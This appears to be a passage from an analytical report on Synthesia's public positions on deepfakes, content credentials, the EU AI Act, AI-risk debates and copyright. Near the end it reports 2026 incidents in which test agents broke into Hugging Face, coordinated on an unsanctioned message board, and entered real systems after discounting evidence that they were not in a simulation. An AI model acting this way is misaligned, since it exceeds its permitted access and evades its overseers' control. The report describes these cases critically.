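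The help page also bans "polarizing rhetorics" that undermine the democratic process. Enforcing this could require a more political judgement than fact-checking does. A candidate who calls the electoral system rigged might be inciting people to reject a fair result or complaining about gerrymandering, and looking up the candidate's identity will not show which.

A state broadcaster poses a similar problem because it is a real organisation and can supply a presenter who consents. If it wanted to broadcast the House of News scripts, Synthesia would have to turn down the customer or judge the content. So the company avoids ruling on truth in most cases, mainly by turning away most political speakers. That is reasonable for a maker of workplace videos, but Voica's claim is broader.

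### Content credentials and watermarks

Voica's March 2024 post also described ways to identify a video after it leaves the platform. Synthesia had begun trials of content credentials (C2PA), which are signed data attached to a file to record how it was made. The software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the tool used, and signs the record with a secret key. A viewer's software can then recompute the hash and check the signature against the signer's public certificate. If both match, the viewer knows who signed the video and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether what the presenter says is true.

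Credentials are easy to lose. Social networks and messaging apps may discard them when compressing an upload, screen recordings do not copy them, and propagandists can remove them. Their absence is weak evidence that a video is deceptive, because most honest videos have none. Credentials would not have helped Venezuelans much when they saw the House of News clips on television, because viewers cannot inspect the file behind a tweet shown on air. They are more useful to a newsroom that receives an original file and wants to confirm its source.

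Synthesia also puts a visible watermark on videos from its free plan. Ordinary viewers can see it without special software, but someone can crop it out or avoid it by paying for a subscription. A subscription cost $30 a month when Graphika investigated Wolf News, which a state-backed campaign could easily afford. Synthesia forbids customers to remove watermarks, but this does not bind other people who edit copies they find online. Voica hoped that the industry would later add invisible watermarks, which hide a signal in the picture and can survive some compression, but he accepted that there was "no perfect solution".

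### How large is the problem?

Audiences for political deepfakes vary widely in size. In June 2025, Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* (2025) examined a speech in which Ibrahim Traoré, the country's military ruler, appeared to criticise Western media. One copy had 626,000 likes on Facebook, over 2,000 times the view count of the most-watched Wolf News video. Synthesia's consent rule is meant to block clips like this one, which need a particular leader's face.

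Political deepfakes can do harm without changing votes. The Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power* argues that such videos inflate the popularity of rulers like Traoré. He has banned political parties and abolished the independent electoral commission, so the videos can have little effect on elections, but they may make people more willing to put up with his government. Voica says little about this kind of harm in his election post, although the Burkina Faso videos were an early case of it.

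Deepfakes also appear in local politics. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the company's decision to leave a fake video of a British local politician on Facebook. The Board found that the video contained hate speech against refugees. The case supports Voica's argument that social networks often act too late.

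None of this shows that a deepfake has changed an election result. Likes and views measure reach, and many people who liked the Traoré speech may have supported him already. To estimate an effect on votes, researchers would have to compare people who saw a fake with similar people who did not, and then compare the difference with the winning margin. The evidence supports modest precautions, such as Synthesia's ban on political stock avatars, more clearly than it supports making a small campaign buy an enterprise contract.

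The known cases of political misuse of Synthesia are few and fairly old. The AI Incident Database's *Synthesia* page lists three incidents, all dated between December 2022 and February 2023. The absence of later incidents is consistent with the later rules having worked, but the database depends on people noticing and reporting cases. It does not list the scam Tomlinson described, in which Californian investigators say criminals presented a Synthesia avatar called Gary as the chief executive of a cryptocurrency company.

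## Views on AI regulation and on warnings about AI risk

Synthesia first asked lawmakers to punish harmful intent and not regulate the technology itself. By 2026 it had signed a European code that covers AI video regardless of its maker's intent. Voica backed the code but complained about the law behind it. In Computerspeak, he has been much harsher about people who warn of larger dangers from AI.

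### Intent or technique

Riparbelli, the chief executive, set out Synthesia's early position in the company's *On Regulation of Synthetic Media* (2023). He argued that lawmakers cannot settle on a stable definition of AI manipulation. Someone once made the US politician Nancy Pelosi look drunk by slowing down real footage, which took no AI, whereas a phone may use AI to remove a stranger from a family photo. A law aimed at the technique would apply to the family photo but not to the Pelosi video. Riparbelli therefore wanted governments to update existing laws on fraud, harassment and election meddling, and to fill gaps such as the lack of a UK offence of sharing altered nudes.

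He also suggested harsher penalties for offenders who use AI. This raises the problem of definition again, because a court would have to decide whether the offender's software counted as AI before lengthening the sentence. Intent is also hard to prove. A teenager who shares a fake nude of a classmate may have meant it as a joke, even though it harms the classmate.

Later events have weakened Riparbelli's claim that almost all misuse came from open-source projects rather than commercial products. Heywood and Znaty, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, describe how people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of others without consent. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation in January 2026, and the data protection regulator followed in February. However, the Grok case supports another part of Riparbelli's post, which said companies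 should take reasonable steps such as moderation and identity checks.

Synthesia had already written to Ofcom in 2022, in an unsigned reply to a call for evidence on online safety. It said that deepfakes are not always malicious and that people often make them with ordinary editing tools, but it didn't ask for a law based on intent. It also said that its own rules went further than the law required, that it screened all content, and that stock avatars could not present political content. By the end of that year, propagandists had used stock avatars for this purpose. Synthesia left many of Ofcom's questions blank, including one on which safety features the whole industry should adopt, where its experience would have been useful.

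Neither document can be credited to Voica. Riparbelli signed one, the other has no named author, and the earliest policy post with Voica's name dates from March 2024.

### Who can afford the AI Act

In 2024, Voica argued that the EU AI Act creates "a two-class system" because large companies can absorb fines and legal bills, while startups cannot. He proposed giving startups cloud credits and access to computing power and data.

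Voica's argument is stronger for legal bills than for fines. The Act caps fines for breaching the transparency duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A startup with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay €300 million. Legal bills don't shrink with company size in the same way, because a ten-person startup may need as much help as a bank to work out whether its product falls under the Act. The proposed remedy would make startups more competitive, but cloud credits don't cover legal fees, so compliance would not become much cheaper. Synthesia itself, valued at $4 billion, is now hard to count among the poorer companies.

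Nearly 30 founders and investors made the same argument in June 2025 in an open letter asking the EU to pause the Act. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) names Steffen Tjerrild, Synthesia's chief operating officer, among the signatories. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish healthcare company Kry, drafted the letter after Sweden's prime minister called for a freeze. The letter described the rollout as "a rushed ticking time bomb". Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's next company, told Sifted that bigger companies would probably be fine because they could afford compliance.

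Voica, whom Sifted quoted but did not list as a signatory, argued instead that without a shared baseline, each member state would have to interpret and enforce the rules in its own way, which would create "costly compliance walls" between countries. The Act is a single text that binds every member state, so his complaint was about missing guidance. It had some merit, because the final draft of a code of practice for generative AI was due that week and the rules it explained were to apply within weeks.

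A pause could have helped if EU officials had used it to write common guidance, because companies would then have faced fewer conflicting interpretations. But if officials had done nothing during the pause, national governments might have passed their own AI laws, adding to the fragmentation Voica was worried about.

The EU answered that there would be "no pause", as Sifted reported in July. But that November, the European Commission proposed amendments that would postpone the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Tiulkanov (2025), who teaches courses on the Act, noted that these amendments had been split from a wider package of digital laws so that they could move faster. The high-risk category includes AI that evaluates job applicants. Riparbelli expects Synthesia to sell a product that interviews applicants, so the delay may affect the company more than its training videos would suggest.

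### What the Act requires of an AI video

The Act divides labelling duties between the company that supplies an AI system and the organisation that uses it. In *Avatars and the EU AI Act*, Saunders gives the example of a business that makes a staff training video with Synthesia. Synthesia, as the provider, must put a machine-readable mark in the file. The business, as the deployer, must tell viewers that the avatar is AI-generated. For artistic work, the deployer may disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil the viewer's enjoyment.

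Saunders's example is less clear-cut than it looks, because the deployer's duty applies to what the Act calls a "deep fake", which it defines more broadly than this report does. The Act's definition covers AI content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A stock avatar resembles the actor behind it, so a realistic training video could count even though it doesn't show a minister saying something they never said. A video with an obviously cartoonish presenter probably would not.

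Under a third duty, people who interact directly with an AI system must be told that it is AI, unless this is obvious. The interactive avatar with Voica's face in Synthesia's newsroom is a good test of that exception because it becomes less obviously AI as it gets more convincing.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, though lawmakers gave generators already on sale a few extra months to add the machine-readable marks. National authorities do much of the enforcement, so Voica's worry about divergent interpretations still applies. A voluntary code of practice is meant to reduce this risk by describing how to comply.

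Voica's *Supporting the European Code of Practice on AI-generated content* (June 2026) welcomed the code. It argued that responsibility has to run from model developers through to the platforms that distribute videos, because no single company controls the whole chain, and that "the right obligations, implemented well, make AI video more trustworthy, not less useful". His *Synthesia among the first AI video companies*, from the following month, explained the decision to sign by saying that viewers need to know what they're looking at.

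This differs considerably from Riparbelli's 2023 post. The Act's labelling rule regulates the technique, so even an honest onboarding video needs a label because of how it was made. Synthesia can easily accept the rule, since a bank's employees rarely mind learning that the presenter of their fire safety video is an avatar. The rule does less to stop scammers, who will not label their videos. It may help indirectly if viewers come to expect labels on honest AI videos, but viewers may also start to trust any video without one.

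Voica supports the labelling code but dislikes the wider Act. In October 2025 he used Bluesky to advertise a webinar on complying with Europe's AI rules, calling the Act a "lemon" and promising experts who had managed to make good lemonade from it. A company can also make money by helping customers comply with the Act.

### The easy certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Auditors check, for example, whether the organisation has assessed the risks of its systems and made someone responsible for them. Voica told Maddyness that Synthesia could "sail through" certification because it already had ethical principles, and that competitors without content moderation would probably struggle.

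That is believable, but the certificate covers management processes and does not measure how many harmful videos get through. It also does not prove compliance with the AI Act, although Voica said the standard adopts some of the Act's principles.

He also said that Synthesia was "the first company to be certified", without limiting the claim to AI video or to Europe. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to outside auditors, so no single issuer can confirm the claim, and it rests on Voica's word. In June 2026 Riparbelli made a similar claim about the labelling code, saying Synthesia was the first European company to sign it. The title of Voica's July post put Synthesia "among the first AI video companies" to sign. Both statements can be true, but the second is safer to repeat.

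Voica told Maddyness that early safeguards are a business advantage. Synthesia's executives still asked for a pause, when one would expect them to welcome strict rules that force rivals to catch up. The best explanation is that Voica objected to unclear rules and varying enforcement, since a company can be good at moderation and still not want to pay lawyers in several countries. The business advantage is harder to reconcile with the claim that startups cannot afford to comply, because Synthesia says it adopted its own safeguards when it was a startup. To make both arguments, Voica would need to separate the cost of safety work from the cost of paperwork and show that the Act mostly adds paperwork costs.

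### Riparbelli's harsher version

Riparbelli has been blunter, telling Sifted in July 2025 that Brexit might turn out to have saved the UK economy because Britain would not be following "all these stupid regulations". He also said he loved Europe and had kept the company there despite many chances to move to the US. Sifted reported that he too had signed the pause letter.

His Brexit argument could hold for a British company that sells only in the UK, but it works poorly for Synthesia, because the Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. In Synthesia's *Victor Riparbelli attends G7 AI lunch in Évian* (2026), he said that 95% of the companies in Germany's DAX 40 index and 87.5% of those in France's CAC 40 use the platform. To keep those customers, Synthesia would have to follow the Act wherever it was based.

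Riparbelli's G7 remarks, which Voica posted, are friendlier to regulators. Riparbelli said Synthesia had spent months working with the European AI Office to make the labelling code workable. He asked leaders to focus less on who has the biggest model and more on the applications that businesses buy. Voica made much the same case to Sîrbu a month later, saying that Europe has a lot of experience in integrating AI and building applications with it. They may be right about Europe's strengths, though one would also expect an applications company to say this.

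Riparbelli then complained that "we spend too much energy" on the worst case. He said that nobody can predict the future and that people find it easier to imagine the jobs a technology will destroy than the jobs it will create. His point about jobs is a useful correction to employment forecasts, but the unpredictability of the future doesn't support his conclusion, because if nobody can predict what AI will do, nobody can rule out the worst case.

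### The quarrel over AI risk

Voica writes about worst-case AI scenarios in Computerspeak, where he has criticized Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher who published a long forecast in 2024. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner extended trends in computing power, spending and algorithms, and concluded that AI would be able to do any remote job by about 2027. He expected AI to then speed up AI research and become vastly superhuman about a year later.

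Voica responded in *Computerspeak* with a post called "If we are serious about p(doom), we should also discuss p(human)". P(doom) is shorthand for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Voica's title suggests that such estimates leave out people. This is a reasonable complaint about a chart that depends on somebody building ten-gigawatt data centres, though people may choose to build them. Aschenbrenner's reputation also held up better than his critics might have expected. Fortune (2025) found that some dismissed him as hype, while investors credited his essays and early bets with unusual foresight.

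Some people who worry about AI also dislike p(doom). *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that explaining how a development raises or lowers a risk is more convincing than adjusting "an arbitrary-seeming doom number". Another post there, *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety*, argues for safety work even though its author's estimate of doom is low. The author, who favours markets and technology, expects angry voters to demand regulation once AI takes their jobs, and wants careful researchers ready to write it, arguing that "the alternative to good regulations isn't no regulations; it's bad regulations." Voica could accept that argument without changing his mind about extinction.

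Voica's tone hardened in February 2025, after the AI Action Summit in Paris. In a piece about the summit, he declared the end of the "AI grift industrial complex", which he said consisted of "alarmists, doomers, skeptics, privacy and safety fanatics, and other conspiracy theorists". He wrote that the summit had left them at fringe events, without anyone who mattered in the audience. In a Bluesky post promoting the piece, reposted by Computerspeak (2025), he accused them of having "hijacked the public discourse" for more than two years.

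The list groups people who disagree with one another. Doomers think AI will become extremely powerful, many sceptics think it is oversold, and a privacy campaigner may have no view on either question. "Grift" is also an accusation of dishonesty, and supporting it would require evidence about particular people's motives.

Voica was mostly right about what happened in Paris. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported that the summit largely celebrated AI's benefits. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes discussions of losing control of advanced AI as side events. The blogger thezvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, saw the same shift and thought it was a disaster for international cooperation. But not all the critics were on the fringe. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute and oppose the concentration of power in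 a few AI companies, attended as delegates, according to their *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*.

The best reply to Voica is that a guest list is not evidence about risk. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford points to an international scientific report, supported by more than 30 nations, that described emerging evidence that AI could help with hacking or biological attacks, or escape human control, while acknowledging that progress might be slow. The organisers moved the report to a side event, which shows what they wanted to discuss but doesn't change the report's findings.

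Voica had said goodbye to his opponents with "adieu et à bientôt" ("farewell and see you soon"), but the debate continued. By June 2026, discussion of AI safety had entered the political mainstream, according to Hiscott (2026) in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

Events in 2026 made his dismissal look worse. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models entered real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation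 and discounted evidence that they were not.

None of this establishes that AI will cause a catastrophe. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, which is far from trying to take over. But in these incidents AI systems got around restrictions to pursue a goal. Safety researchers had warned about this, and Voica had classed such warnings as conspiracy theories. Goedecke, a software blogger with mixed feelings about AI risk, seems about right in writing that the behaviour of current agents appears to vindicate many of the doomers' early worries, but that today's models are much more human than the alien minds in their scenarios.

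The incidents also show a limit to the lesson Voica took from social media, that companies should look for risks early. At Synthesia, that mainly means stopping people from misusing a tool, and checking a customer's script does nothing about an agent that misbehaves on its own. A week before the Paris post, Voica had written that software engineers were using reasoning models as thinking partners instead of expecting them to produce flawless code alone. This was a fair description of early 2025, but anyone who still pictured AI that way would have had little reason to worry about 700 agents attacking a website.

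### DeepSeek and the Cold War

Voica has also objected to alarm about China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the training cost. The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI 'Arms Race' With China* (2025) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Voica thought the comparison was misleading. He saw R1 as "a great example of dogged engineering" rather than a sudden leap with military consequences, and he said people who treated it as a move in a zero-sum war were sharing "cringe geopolitical takes".

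Others shared Voica's criticism of talk about an AI race with China. The Diplomat observed that American technology executives have a financial interest in talking up an arms race. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, criticised similar rhetoric, quoting a Palantir executive who told analysts that "we are at war with China". Kak and Myers West, two of the summit's critics, complained in their Paris statement about the "false urgency of the global AI arms race". Voica agreed with them about China in the same month that he celebrated the critics' exclusion.

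His description of R1 is more convincing than the implication that AI has little to do with geopolitics. A year later, Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive had compared AI chips to nuclear weapons, and that the head of Google DeepMind had said China was only months behind the US. These executives have interests of their own, but when governments and leading companies act as if AI decides the balance of power, their actions affect export controls and military budgets whether or not they are right.

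### Copyright and "low-resource cultures"

Writing about copyright in November 2024, Voica discussed a report by the investment firm MMC Ventures that compared AI training with the music industry's move from Napster, where people shared songs without paying, to Spotify, which pays for licences. The report called for fair compensation and more efficient rights management. This suggests that AI developers should pay for what they use, as Synthesia pays its actors.

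Three months later, British creative industries launched Make It Fair, a campaign against the use of their work to train AI without permission or payment. Voica examined several proposed solutions, including one from the musician Imogen Heap, in a post titled "How restrictive AI regulation could lead to low-resource cultures". The title adapts a term from language technology, "low-resource language", which means a language with too little usable data to train good AI models. The worry is presumably that a culture whose books and songs are off limits would be similarly neglected.

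Some evidence supports the linguistic half of this analogy. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) estimates that countries with low-resource languages have a share of AI users about 20% lower than their wealth and demographics would predict. It attributes the gap to weaker models, though a regression across countries cannot rule out every other difference between the countries as a cause.

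The analogy is weak for Britain, because English has more training data than any other language and would still have plenty if every living British songwriter opted out. It is stronger for Romanian, which Voica had discussed in an earlier post on low-resource languages, because each withheld archive would be a larger share of the total. Even there, a developer could pay for the archive. Licences might cost so much that developers skipped small cultures altogether, but a government could then subsidise them without taking away the authors' right to refuse. That solution should appeal to Voica, who insists on consent before copying a face.
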